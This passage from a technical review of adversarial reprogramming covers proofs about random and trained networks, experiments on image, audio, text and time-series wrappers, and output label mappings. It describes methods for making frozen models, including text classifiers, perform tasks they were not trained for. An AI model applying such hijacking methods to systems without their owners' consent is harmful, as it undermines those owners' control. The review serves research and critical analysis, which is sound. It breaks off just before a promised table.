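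With τ at 0.05 and a guaranteed accuracy of about 97%, the constants from their proof put the bound for a "sufficiently large" network at a width of well over a million units and at least as many inputs. Smaller networks may also work, but the proof doesn't cover them. The proof also constructs the program from full knowledge of the weights and the prototype, and leaves open whether gradient descent would find one. Ye and colleagues observe that earlier theory of reprogramming relied on structural assumptions about the source network. Here, the assumptions are a single hidden layer and a particular distribution of weights.

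The target task is also easy. A linear classifier that compares each example with φ would do well on it, so the corollary is not evidence that random networks contain sophisticated computations. It does show that a fixed random network can behave like many different linear classifiers depending on the program, which no linear source network can do.

### How long training can prevent reprogramming

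Englert and Lazić prove that trained weights can be worse for reprogramming than random ones. Their proof covers the same kind of network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on orthogonally separable data. In such data, any two examples of the same class have a positive inner product, and any two examples of different classes have an inner product of zero or less. The starting weights need only meet mild conditions, such as that each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large.

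If training continues indefinitely, every hidden unit either comes to point in one of two directions or becomes negligible compared with the others. These directions are v₁ and v₋₁, the shortest vectors that have an inner product of at least 1 with every example of their own class. Up to scale, the network ends up computing

ReLU(v₁·x) − ReLU(v₋₁·x)

however many hidden units it has. A random network offers a program many different units to switch off or keep, but now there are effectively only two.

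Proposition 4 of the paper gives the consequence for the target task with prototypes φ and −φ. Let m be 1 or −1, depending on which sign of the output stands for which class, and let θ be the angle between v₁ − v₋₁ and φ. If m·cos θ is negative, every possible program satisfies

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2·exp(−2dτ²cos²θ)

For instance, with 10,000 inputs, τ = 0.05 and cos θ = −0.3, no program can exceed 50.6%. For a fixed angle, the limit approaches 50% as d grows, provided the difficulty 1/τ grows more slowly than √d.

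To see why the bound holds, take m = 1 and suppose the program adds no more to v₁·x than to v₋₁·x. The output for a positive example can then be positive only if v₁·x is already greater than v₋₁·x. This is rarely true of positive examples, because v₁ − v₋₁ points away from φ, so the network gets nearly all of them wrong. If the program instead adds more to v₁·x, the same argument shows that the network gets nearly all negative examples wrong. In either case, total accuracy is only about a half even if the network classifies the other class perfectly.

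How much this bound matters depends on the angle. For a prototype picked at random, the cosine is typically about 1/√d, and the exponent shrinks to around −2τ². With τ at 0.05, the upper limit is 99.75%, so the bound is informative only when the target task substantially opposes the direction the network learned. The condition on m also matters. If the user fixes the meaning of the signs in advance, half of all possible prototypes fall under the proposition, but a user who inspects the network first can swap the two answers so that the proposition no longer applies.

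Whether the toy network can be reprogrammed also depends on how the user reads its output, a dependence that Englert and Lazić don't discuss. The network is exactly what their limit produces for a training set with one positive example, (1, 0), and one negative example, (0, 1/2). No program can make its output positive for x = 1 and negative for x = −1. Yet with p₂ = −10 the outputs are 1 and 0, so a user who can see these values can get both answers right by setting the threshold at 1/2. The failure comes from the combination of a trained network, a program and an output mapping that reads only the sign.

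Englert and Lazić did not test the effect of long training experimentally, but suggested doing so in future work. ImageNet classifiers are also far from meeting the conditions of the proof. They have many layers and labels, and their training images aren't orthogonally separable, because two bright photographs have a positive inner product even when they show different objects. The proposition is best taken as a counterexample to the idea that more training always makes a network easier to reprogram.

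### Untrained networks in experiments

The first experiments with random networks suggested that training makes a network easier to reprogram. Elsayed and colleagues gave their six ImageNet architectures random weights and searched for MNIST programs in the same way as before. Five reached between 10.3 and 45.4% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The sixth, the 50-layer ResNet, reached 93.3%, less than two percentage points below its trained version. The team found the search on random networks very difficult and concluded that the source task is important for reprogramming. Englert and Lazić cite later work by Zheng and colleagues, who also had much less success with untrained networks.

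The ResNet had no knowledge acquired from photographs, so its result was already hard to reconcile with the view that reprogramming needs such knowledge. The failures may instead come from the poor scaling of random weights that Elsayed and colleagues mentioned. Small errors of scale multiply across the layers of a deep network. After 50 layers, a signal that each layer weakens by 10% falls to about 0.5% of its original strength, and one that each layer strengthens by 10% grows more than a hundredfold.

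Networks of this kind normally use batch normalisation to control the scale of the values passing through them. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a measure of spread, so that the results have a standard size. During training, it computes these statistics from the current batch and keeps a running record, which it applies when the network is in use. An untrained network has no such record, and in the software that Englert and Lazić used, the default mean is 0 and the default variance is 1. With these settings, the network behaves as if it had no normalisation.

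Englert and Lazić corrected this without training the networks. They generated 50 images with random pixel values, sent them through each random network as one batch so that the normalisation layers could record the means and variances, and then froze everything. The networks had still never processed a photograph or a digit, and no label had influenced their weights.

Englert and Lazić tried two ways of combining a digit with a program. One was a frame like that of 2018, with digits of various sizes. The other was a blend, in which they enlarged the digit to fill the picture and took a weighted average of digit and program at each pixel. The blend generally worked better. The table shows accuracies in per cent on random networks for a blend in which the digit has a weight of about 4.6% and is only faintly visible, and for a frame with proportions close to those of 2018. Englert and Lazić's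 figures are averages over five sets of random weights. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), which both have ten classes.

| Architecture | MNIST, frame (Elsayed and colleagues) | MNIST, frame (Englert and Lazić) | MNIST, blend | Fashion-MNIST, blend | Kuzushiji-MNIST, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | not tested | 88.5 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
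| ResNet-50 | not tested | 67.2 | 91.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| Inception V3 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |

With the frame, three of the four architectures tested in both studies did much better in Englert and Lazić's study than in 2018. Normalisation is the most likely explanation, although the two teams also used different software and search settings, and the fourth architecture, the 50-layer ResNet V2, did worse. A longer search can't explain the improvement, because Englert and Lazić went through the training digits only 20 times, compared with more than 300 times for the random Inception V3 in 2018.

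Training still seems to help. With a similar frame, the trained networks of 2018 reached 95.0 to 97.5% on MNIST, well above the 33.6 to 88.5% in the table. But those programs came from a much longer search, and Englert and Lazić didn't reprogram trained networks under their own settings, so we can't tell from these figures how much training helps. The blend brings most random networks to around 90%, which is about what a linear classifier achieves on MNIST. This is consistent with the programs working roughly as in the theory, where suppressing the unhelpful units leaves something close to a linear classifier. EfficientNet-B0 did better, averaging 95.1% when the digit's weight in the blend was about 46%. That is as good as the weakest trained networks of 2018 and better than linear classifiers.

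The search was unreliable. For some digit sizes and blends, some trials found no working program while others with the same architecture succeeded. The frame results for Inception V3 with somewhat larger digits averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 35.7 points. A successful trial proves that a good program exists for at least that set of random weights, so the architecture is less likely to be what limits accuracy. For the failed trials, as for CIFAR-10 in 2018, it is still unknown whether a good program existed and the search missed it.

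Training on photographs is not necessary for MNIST, but it may be for harder tasks. Accuracy was lower on the Japanese characters, at 42.9 to 75.6%, and the study didn't test CIFAR-10, which had been difficult even for trained networks.

### Learning only the biases

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) shows how much freely chosen biases can do, which is relevant if a program amounts to a set of biases. The paper considers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose incoming and outgoing weights are random and frozen. It proves that, if the layer is wide enough, some choice of hidden biases will probably make the network approximate any given continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. A finite width is sufficient for any permitted error and any permitted probability of failure.

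The proof again depends on switching units off. A classical theorem guarantees that some ordinary network with suitable weights approximates the desired function. A sufficiently large collection of random units will very probably include a group whose weights almost match those of that network. Very negative biases switch off all the other units, leaving the matching group to approximate the function. The proof needs extremely large networks. To imitate a network with one input, three hidden units and one output, with each parameter accurate to within 0.05 and a 90% chance of success, it requires 8.34 × 10¹² hidden units. Williams and colleagues therefore present it as an existence proof, not as an estimate of the width needed.

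Training only the biases works much better in practice. In one experiment, a network with 32,000 hidden units kept the same random weights for seven datasets of 28-by-28-pixel images, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, and only its biases were trained for each dataset. On most of them it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, which had about 25 million trainable values. It did significantly worse only on Kuzushiji-MNIST.

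Williams and colleagues also compared learned biases with a cruder method that only keeps or removes each hidden unit. On MNIST, with 10,000 hidden units, learned biases gave 93.4% accuracy and removing units gave 91.9%, so choosing which random units to keep was enough for most of the accuracy. The earlier experiments on random features had all trained a classifier on top of the features, which left open whether the outgoing weights could be random too. Here those weights are random and fixed, and the choice of active units alone directs the signals to the right outputs.

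The theorem doesn't imply that some program can make any wide network do any task, because it assumes that each hidden unit's bias can be set independently. A program can only produce biases of the form w_j·p, and it has no more adjustable numbers than the input has values. In a network with 784 inputs, one per pixel of a digit, and 32,000 hidden units, a program would have only 784 numbers to control 32,000 biases. The theorem achieves its accuracy by widening the hidden layer while the input size stays fixed, but Englert and Lazić can set all the biases freely only if the hidden layer is no wider than the input. Extra pixels around the target image would give the program more control, but the source network's input size limits how many there can be.

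The theorem allows a bias to be as negative as necessary, but a program is also restricted by the range of pixel values. If its values must stay between −1 and 1, it can only shift a unit by a limited amount, which depends on the size of the unit's frozen weights. If a unit responds strongly to the target input, the largest permitted shift may not switch it off. Reducing the contrast of the target input can help, which may be why the blends above worked best for most architectures when the digit was faint.

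In convolutional networks the control is coarser still, because each pixel contributes to many units. Changing a pixel to suppress one unit also shifts the bias of every other unit whose patch contains it. A program can influence the biases of deeper layers only through the outputs of the frozen layers before them.

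## Turning other kinds of data into valid inputs

A program that adds the same constants to every input can only shift biases, but the formula h(f(g(x))) allows the input transformation g to be more complex. Researchers have since tried designs ranging from very small constant patterns to trained networks. Data other than images also needs different designs, since a sentence, for example, can't be surrounded by a coloured frame. A more capable g often raises accuracy, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the source network or g is performing the task.

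### One pattern for every image

The 2018 method keeps the target image small and places the program around it as a frame. The overlay method enlarges the target image to the network's full input size and adds a learned value to each color channel of every pixel. For a 224 × 224 input, an overlay has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 learned values.

*Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compared the frame and overlay designs on 11 image datasets, using ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B32 networks trained on ImageNet. ViT-B32 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. Average accuracy rose from 43.9% with a frame to 46.9% with an overlay on ResNet-18, from 49.2% to 52.1% on ResNet-50, and from 53.1% to 64.7% on ViT-B32.

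Much of the transformer's improvement comes from the size of the target image. With a frame, a CIFAR-10 photograph was 32 pixels wide in a 384-pixel-wide input, less than 1% of the area, and the transformer classified 62.4% of the photographs correctly. When the photograph filled the input and the pattern covered only a narrow strip along its edges, accuracy rose to 96.6%. The same change helped the convolutional networks far less, raising ResNet-18 from 65.5% to 68.6% and ResNet-50 from 76.6% to 77.4%. All six networks in the 2018 experiments were also convolutional, so the tiny photographs may not have been the main reason for their weak CIFAR-10 results. The comparison with those experiments is loose, because Cai and colleagues also matched the labels to the target classes during training instead of fixing them in advance.

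An overlay can also hurt performance. On photographs of textures, the transformer scored 43.7% with a frame and 37.7% with a full overlay. Cai and colleagues saw a similar drop on ResNet-18 and suspect that the added noise obscures the texture the network has to recognise.

An overlay doesn't need anything like 150,000 independent values. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoR-VP*, build one from two narrow tables of numbers for each colour channel. Table B has 224 rows and 4 columns, table A has 4 rows and 224 columns, and the overlay is their matrix product:

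g(x) = resize(x) + B·A

The value added to a pixel is the sum of four products, each of a number for the pixel's row and a number for its column. The three channels together need only 5,376 learned numbers, 28 times fewer than a full overlay. Since each number affects a whole row or column, distant parts of the picture depend on some of the same numbers.

Jin and colleagues report that their low-rank method beats AutoVP, an earlier system that mostly relied on frames, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But their method also trains a new output layer on the frozen network's internal features, so its output mapping is a linear probe. They measured the two parts separately on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives percentage accuracies for a vision transformer, Swin-B (a related design) and ResNet-18.

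| Learned pattern | Trained output layer | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 36.09 | 80.61 | 40.79 |
| yes | no | 41.76 | 82.15 | 57.45 |
| no | yes | 82.75 | 86.54 | 65.17 |
| yes | yes | 84.40 | 88.28 | 68.28 |

The trained layer provides most of the accuracy, and the pattern adds 1.7 to 3.1 points. For ViT-B/16, the pattern accounts for about 5,000 of the 159,000 learned values and the output layer for nearly all the rest, so this is a good linear probe with a small correction to its input. The pattern matters more without a trained layer, at least for ResNet-18, where it adds almost 17 points. Jin and colleagues also found that the best number of columns in B was 4 with a trained output layer but about 16 with a label table, which suggests that the pattern must be more complex when the output mapping can't adapt.

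In the first row, nothing about the input is learned, yet Swin-B gets 80.61% with its labels matched to the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Those classes come from ImageNet, so the task is very close to the network's source task. Such results are useful to an engineer who wants an accurate classifier, but they can't show that a network can do something unrelated to its training.

### A time series inside a sound recording

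A digital sound recording is a sequence of numbers, so a constant pattern can surround another sequence just as it surrounds an image of a digit. In *Voice2Series*, Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) made networks that recognise 35 spoken words in one-second recordings classify time series, such as heartbeats, engine sensor readings and bone outlines traced as curves. The source networks were small, with 200,000 to 300,000 weights, and recognised about 97% of the words.

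A one-second recording contains about 16,000 values, while most of the series have fewer than 1,000. For example, the method writes a heartbeat's 96 values into an otherwise silent recording and fills the remaining positions with a learned pattern, which is the same for every heartbeat. It can also place up to ten copies of the series at equal intervals. The method randomly assigns each target class an equal share of the 35 words and scores the class by the average probability of its words.

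Yang and colleagues tested the method on 30 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification. On each, they compared their better network with the best published result they knew of, whichever method had produced it. The reprogrammed network won on 13 datasets, tied on 6 and lost on 11. Its average accuracy was 89.37%, against 88.02% for the published results. (The text of the paper gives the gain as 1.84 points, which doesn't match these averages.)

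The reprogrammed word recogniser does surprisingly well, given that it competes with a different specialist method on every dataset. But nearly all of its lead in the average comes from three datasets, on worm movements, lightning and finger bones, where it won by 11 to 16 points. On the other 27, the two averages are practically equal. Many of the datasets are also tiny (one has 28 training examples), so a difference of a few points may be chance.

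Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same speech network on the time series, without a learned pattern, and got an average accuracy of 57.57%. They attribute this to the shortage of training data. But the fine-tuned network scored 9.52% on a dataset with seven classes, where guessing would give about 14%, and 50% on several datasets with two classes. These figures look more like failed training than the limits of fine-tuning. Both the fine-tuned and reprogrammed networks reached 100% on the lightning data, so the biggest improvements don't necessarily depend on reprogramming.

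The main comparison doesn't include an untrained speech network, so it can't separate the contribution of learning to recognise words from what any suitably scaled network of this shape would provide.

### The Voice2Series error bound

Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why their method works. They measure error as the distance between two lists of numbers, the probabilities that the network assigns to its K labels and the ideal answer, which has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Their theorem states that, for the best program,

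target error ≤ source error + 2√K · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of logits, those for the wrapped target examples and those for ordinary source examples. Imagine each set as a cloud of points. W is the average distance that the points of one cloud have to travel to form the other, if one pairs them up as economically as possible.

The argument relies on two differences. The first is between the network's output for a wrapped heartbeat and its output for a spoken word, and the second is between its output for the spoken word and the word's correct label. The first should be small if wrapped heartbeats produce much the same logits as spoken words. The average of the second is the source error. Reprogramming should therefore work well when the source network is accurate and the program makes foreign data produce logits similar to those of the network's usual data.

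The theorem can't be correct as stated, a problem Yang and colleagues don't discuss. The distance W compares the two clouds as wholes, without taking into account which label belongs to which point. Suppose a network recognises the spoken words "yes" and "no" perfectly, and a coin toss decides each target example's label. The wrapped examples could still produce the same cloud of logits as the spoken words. Source error and W would then both be zero, so the theorem would imply that the network predicts the coin tosses without error.

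The mistake is in a lemma stating that the outputs for a target example and a source example, drawn independently, differ on average by at most 2√K · W. If both examples come from the same distribution, W is zero, but one may be a "yes" and the other a "no", so their outputs can differ. Measuring the distance separately for each class, between examples with corresponding labels, would repair the argument as long as the classes are equally common in both tasks. Ye and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis, already describe the theory as relying on an assumption of alignment between source and target.

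Even a repaired bound would be loose. With 35 labels, 2√K is about 11.8. Yang and colleagues estimated the distance with a substitute that takes less computation, which projects the clouds onto 1,000 random lines, and got an average of 1.829 for their better network. With this value for W, the upper limit on the target error is about 22. But the error can never exceed √2, or about 1.4, the greatest possible distance between a list of probabilities and an ideal answer. For the bound to exclude even the worst possible result, W would have to be below about 0.1.

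The distance may still be a rough indicator. On one dataset, it fell during training along with the test loss. The network with the smaller average distance (1.829 against 1.873) also had the higher average accuracy (89.37% against 87.36%). But one training run and one pair of networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Replacing words through a learned table

Text is made of tokens, which are words or characters from a fixed vocabulary. A program can't add a small number to a token, because there is no token halfway between "who" and "where". In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) instead translate every token of the target text into one that the source network accepts.

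The simplest translation is a substitution cipher, which always replaces a given token with the same substitute. Neekhara and colleagues found that this worked significantly worse than a design that also takes neighbouring tokens into account. Their program is a table θ with five layers, one for each position in a window of five tokens. Every layer has a row for each token t of the target vocabulary, and the row gives a score to every token of the source vocabulary. To choose the substitute at position i, the program adds up five rows,

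scores = θ₁[tᵢ₋₂] + θ₂[tᵢ₋₁] + θ₃[tᵢ] + θ₄[tᵢ₊₁] + θ₅[tᵢ₊₂]

and converts the sums into probabilities, from which it draws a source token.

Choosing a token is an abrupt step with no useful gradient, so during training the team fed the network blends of tokens, with some random noise in the proportions. They gradually sharpened the blends until each was close to a single token. This procedure, called the Gumbel-Softmax trick, requires access to the network's weights. The team also trained programs using only the network's predicted labels, but these were less accurate.

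One example shows what the programs learn. The source network sorts English questions by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a description. The target task is to identify the language a surname comes from, and the label table pairs "person" with Portuguese. The program turns the letters of "Henriques" into "other always live What Who does ind Who gold is off", and the network answers "person". The output for "Ferreiro" also contains "Who" twice. Evidently the program itself has learned that certain letter combinations are typical of Portuguese, and it maps them to a word that the network associates with people.

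The experiments covered three source tasks: sorting questions into 6 types, sorting surnames into 18 languages, and telling positive from negative film reviews. The target tasks were sorting surnames into 5 languages, sorting questions into the same 6 types, and telling positive from negative Arabic tweets. The experiments used three architectures: an LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time while updating a memory; a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text from both ends; and a convolutional network. The table gives accuracies in per cent for trained source networks, with those for untrained ones in brackets.

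| Source task | Target task | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames, 5 languages | 97.03 (44.33) | 99.66 (63.14) | 99.22 (93.06) |
| Questions | Arabic tweets | 87.50 (50.00) | 83.50 (70.00) | 87.25 (76.25) |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Questions | 95.23 (28.23) | 97.15 (80.01) | 97.61 (33.45) |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Arabic tweets | 84.75 (51.50) | 84.25 (69.25) | 86.50 (60.00) |
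| Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 88.25 (50.50) | 86.75 (84.00) | 87.00 (84.25) |

After reprogramming, the trained text classifiers were nearly as accurate as networks of the same types trained directly on the target tasks. The directly trained networks reached almost 100% on the surnames, 96.7 to 98.3% on the questions and 87.3 to 88.8% on the tweets. The image networks reprogrammed for CIFAR-10 lost more accuracy relative to direct training.

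The wrapper is also far more powerful than a frame. With 955 tokens in the tweets and 1,205 in the questions, its table has more than 5.7 million values, learned from 1,600 tweets. The wrapper responds to combinations of tokens in the target text and makes a nonlinear choice at every position. Neekhara and colleagues recognised the risk that the program could do the classifying by itself. They rejected a translation network as the input transformation because it would need at least as much computation as a new classifier.

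One of the two controls was a simple classifier with the same window of five tokens and a single convolutional layer. It reached 71.51% on the surnames, 83.77% on the questions and 74.75% on the tweets, well below the reprogrammed networks. The researchers conclude that the program exploits features the source network has learned.

Their second control, untrained networks, undermines that conclusion for two of the three target tasks. With the same kind of wrapper, a convolutional network with random weights reached 93.06% on the surnames and up to 84.25% on the tweets, also far above the simple classifier. A program can therefore beat this classifier even when the source network has learned no features. The extra accuracy could come from the table's choice of tokens, generic nonlinear processing in the network, or both.

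Training still made a difference in every row of the table, but the size of the difference varied widely. For two of the three film-review architectures, it was 2.75 percentage points, or 11 tweets in a test set of 400. For the LSTM trained to classify surnames and reprogrammed to classify questions, it was 67 points. Neekhara and colleagues mention that poorly scaled random weights may have made the search harder, as with the image networks of 2018.

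The LSTM has another likely handicap, which the paper doesn't discuss. It bases its answer on its memory after the last token. With small random weights, the gate that controls forgetting typically stays near one half, so the memory loses about half its content with each new token. After ten more tokens, less than 0.1% of the first token's content would remain. The untrained bidirectional version, which also uses an output from the other end of the text, did much better. A fairer control would give the random LSTM a gate that retains information, just as Englert and Lazić corrected the normalisation of random image networks.

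### Sentences and DNA as pictures

Neekhara and several co-authors later combined the learned table with an image network in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021). The table gives each token a small square of coloured pixels, and the program lays these squares side by side in the order of the text. An ImageNet classifier then receives the mosaic as if it were a photograph. The team applied the method to written texts and DNA sequences.

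Unlike the table for text classifiers, this one maps a token to the same square whatever its neighbours are. If an answer depends on how tokens combine, the source network has to detect the combination in the mosaic. The paper concludes that image networks can "non-trivially solve tasks that require structural analysis of sequences".

How strongly accuracy supports this claim depends on the task. Many texts can be classified fairly well from their words alone, regardless of order. A film review containing "wonderful" and "moving" is probably positive. The table could make squares for favourable words bright and squares for unfavourable words dark, and the network would only have to respond to overall brightness, as it could in the 2018 square-counting task. High accuracy on such texts therefore has to be compared with the accuracy of a classifier that ignores word order. DNA is a harder test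 of structure because its alphabet has only four letters and nearly all the information lies in their order.

### A small network that adapts the pattern to each image

All the image programs described so far add the same values to every picture, which Cai and colleagues argue is a handicap. When they trained a shared overlay on photographs of cats and dogs, the loss on some training images ended up higher than without it. The best pattern width also varied from picture to picture.

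Their solution keeps a shared pattern δ but varies its strength from place to place:

g(x) = resize(x) + δ ⊙ m(x)

Here m is a small convolutional network that takes the enlarged target image and outputs a mask, a grid of numbers that multiply the pattern δ. The mask has one number per colour channel for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Training adjusts m and δ together and leaves the source network frozen. For the ResNets, m has 26,499 weights, which adds about 18% to the number of learned values in a full overlay. For the transformer, it has 102,339.

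The masks raised average accuracy from 46.9 to 52.5% on ResNet-18, from 52.1 to 56.4% on ResNet-50 and from 64.7 to 72.4% on the transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose from 55.9 to 79.1% on photographs of flowers in 102 classes, and from 49.4 to 64.8% on dishes of food in 101 classes. On satellite images, however, the transformer did better with a plain frame (95.9%) than with the masks (93.5%).

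Cai and colleagues prove that the best possible wrapper with masks is at least as good as the best one without. If all the weights in the last layer of m are zero, its output doesn't depend on the image, and suitable constants can make that output any fixed mask, so every ordinary program is a special case of the new design. The same reasoning would apply to any added component that can be switched off, including a complete classifier for the target task, so the theorem doesn't explain where the gain comes from.

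Their measurements of training and test accuracy showed no increase in overfitting. They also argue that overfitting should be no worse because m is tiny compared with the source network. This argument is weaker evidence than the measurements, because the source network's weights are frozen and can't overfit the target data. The size of m should instead be compared with the number of other learned values, to which m adds roughly a fifth.

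A network of 26,499 weights is large enough to do some classification itself. It has about a third as many weights as the fully connected network that classifies 97% of MNIST digits correctly, and convolutional networks generally need fewer weights for images. In principle, m could recognise a kind of flower and then strengthen whichever part of the pattern pushes the source network towards the right label. That would be a mild version of the transformation that recognises a digit and outputs a photograph of a goldfish.

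In an experiment on ResNet-18, Cai and colleagues removed the shared pattern and added the output of the small network m directly to the image. Average accuracy was 42.6%, below the 46.9% of the shared pattern alone, so m can't have been sufficient by itself in the form they tested. On the flowers, however, m reached 32.2%, compared with 23.2% for the shared pattern and 38.7% for the two together, so the part of the wrapper that looks at the image contributes a great deal there. The output of m is coarse, with one colour per block, which may prevent it from steering the source network precisely even when it has recognised the flower. Training the same masks on a random network, or training m directly as a classifier, would show more clearly which network recognises the images.

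### Forecasting with the language model removed

Researchers now also use the word "reprogramming" for methods that change a network's internal representations of its input, as Ye and colleagues note in their 2025 survey. A prominent example is Time-LLM, which Ming Jin and co-authors introduced in 2023 as a way of "reprogramming" a large language model to forecast time series such as electricity use or the weather.

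Time-LLM cuts a time series into short segments. A trained attention layer then expresses each segment as a mixture of vectors derived from a frozen language model's word embeddings, so that the numbers take a form closer to language. This layer can relate segments to the vocabulary nonlinearly. The language model receives a written description of the data followed by the mixed vectors, and a trained output layer converts the result into a forecast.

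In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Tan, Merrill and co-authors tested whether the language model was contributing anything. They took three forecasting methods built on language models, including Time-LLM, and made three reduced versions of each. The first removed the language model, so the input layers fed straight into the output layer. The second replaced it with a single attention layer, and the third with a single transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times. The team trained each reduced version and compared its forecasts with those of the full method.

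The forecasts were no worse without the language model, and in most cases they were slightly better. Pretrained language models also did no better than the same architectures trained from scratch, and they gave no advantage when training data were scarce. The last result matters because scarce data are the main reason for reusing a trained network.

These experiments don't rule out making a frozen language model forecast. Simple methods already forecast well on standard benchmarks, which leaves little for a large model to add. But Time-LLM's accuracy is weak evidence that knowledge acquired from text transfers to time series, because the trained layers around the model could achieve the same accuracy without it. There is better evidence that the trained network contributed in Neekhara and colleagues' text classifiers, since replacing it with a random one always reduced accuracy, though sometimes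 very little for the film-review networks.

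## Turning the network's outputs into answers

A user also has to choose how to map the network's outputs to answers. The mapping can range from a simple, arbitrary table to a powerful trained classifier that combines all the logits. This choice often affects accuracy more than the program does, and it changes how a good result should be interpreted.

### One source label for each answer

The weakest mapping is an arbitrary table fixed in advance, like the one that paired the digits with the first ten ImageNet labels. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) also used such tables in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails, and How to Tell the Difference*. They considered how well a table suits the network, which can be measured by the loss before any program is added. This loss would be low if, for example, the network already classified most handwritten 1s as "goldfish", the label paired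 with 1, and the program would then have little left to do. In their experiments, however, the initial loss made little difference to the final accuracy, which they attribute to the large differences between source and target images.

A user can also build the table from the labels that the network already tends to give, as Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*. The user runs the target training images through the network without a program, counts how often the network gives each source label for each target class, and pairs the classes with their most frequent labels.

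Suppose the target task is to tell dogs from cats, and the network gives the following labels to 100 images of each (the numbers are invented).

| Images | "cocker spaniel" | "English springer" | "Egyptian cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 cats | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The largest count is 80, so "Egyptian cat" stands for cat. Among the remaining classes and labels, the largest count is 50, so "cocker spaniel" stands for dog. "English springer", another breed of dog, isn't in the table, so if the network returns only hard labels, the 55 images with that label get no valid answer and accuracy is (50 + 80)/200 = 65%.

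### Several source labels for one answer

The formula h(f(g(x))) does not require a one-to-one table. If "English springer" also stands for dog, 40 more dogs are classified correctly and accuracy rises to 170/200 = 85%. The 15 cats with that label are still wrong, but they had no valid answer before. No mapping that uses only hard labels can make fewer than the remaining 30 errors on these counts, because each label now stands for the class that receives it most often.

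The gain is smaller when the user can see the logits. With a one-to-one table, the user then compares only the scores for "cocker spaniel" and "Egyptian cat". A dog that the network classifies as an English springer will often score higher as a cocker spaniel than as a cat, so the table would still give the right answer.

Ye and colleagues (2026) let the output mapping for hard labels be any function from source labels to answers. With 1,000 labels and ten answers, there are 10^1000 such functions. Most differ only on labels that the network never assigns to the target examples, so the number that matters for learning can be far smaller.

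### Recounting while the program changes

A table based on counts goes out of date during training because the program changes the labels that the network gives. When Chen and colleagues recounted after training a program for photographs of flowers, several classes had new best labels, including "cardoon", "egret" and "paper towel". They therefore rebuild the table from fresh counts before each pass of training the program on the images. The table changes mostly in the early passes and then settles.

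Chen and colleagues found that recounting helped most on tasks with many classes. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the flowers, which have 102 classes, was 11.0% with an arbitrary table, 20.0% with a table counted once and 27.9% with the recounted table. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the figures were 12.9%, 18.1% and 24.8%. But for ResNeXt-101, a larger network trained on Instagram photographs, recounting lowered accuracy on satellite images from 87.8% to 86.2%.

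Counting helped most on photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, where it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 9.3% to 62.9%. ImageNet contains many of the same breeds, so the table built by counting largely recovers labels that the network had already learned. An arbitrary table discards those labels, so low accuracy with one doesn't mean that the network can't distinguish the classes.

The table built from a single count changed accuracy by only −0.6 to +1.4 points on satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers, which look less like ImageNet photographs. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that the initial match between the table and the network matters little when the two tasks are very different.

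### Weighing the labels by probability

A mapping can also use every label as partial evidence for every answer. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, divide each count by the total for its source label, which estimates the probability of a target class given that label. (They add 1 to each total so that no total is zero.) They then rescale the results so that the weights for each answer add up to 1. In the example above, and without the added 1, this gives:

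| Answer | "cocker spaniel" | "English springer" | "Egyptian cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Cat | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

In the probabilistic mapping, each answer's score is a weighted sum of the logits. Suppose an image has logits of 4, 8 and 5 for the three labels. The one-to-one table gives "cat", because the logit for cat's label is 5 and the logit for dog's is 4. The probabilistic mapping gives "dog", because the weighted sums are about 5.7 for dog and 5.6 for cat.

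A refined version, BLM+, adds up the probabilities that the network gives to its top few labels for each image, instead of counting only the most likely one. For a task with 102 classes, it uses the top 15 labels. Both versions recompute the weights after every pass while the program trains.

Cai and colleagues offer a proof, for two source labels and two answers, that a probabilistic mapping is at least as accurate as a one-to-one table under certain conditions. The proof doesn't explain much of the mapping's advantage, because it treats the weights as chances of picking an answer. Picking at random can't beat always choosing the most likely answer, so a mapping of this kind could only outperform a badly chosen table. The real mapping doesn't pick at random, and its advantage more plausibly comes from using the scores of many labels at once.

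The strongest mapping in Cai and colleagues' comparison is a linear layer on all the logits, trained together with the program. It has a separate weight for each combination of label and answer, or 102,000 weights for the flowers, about as many as the program has adjustable values. They trained a new program for each mapping, with 200 passes through the training images. The table gives average accuracies in per cent over 12 image datasets.

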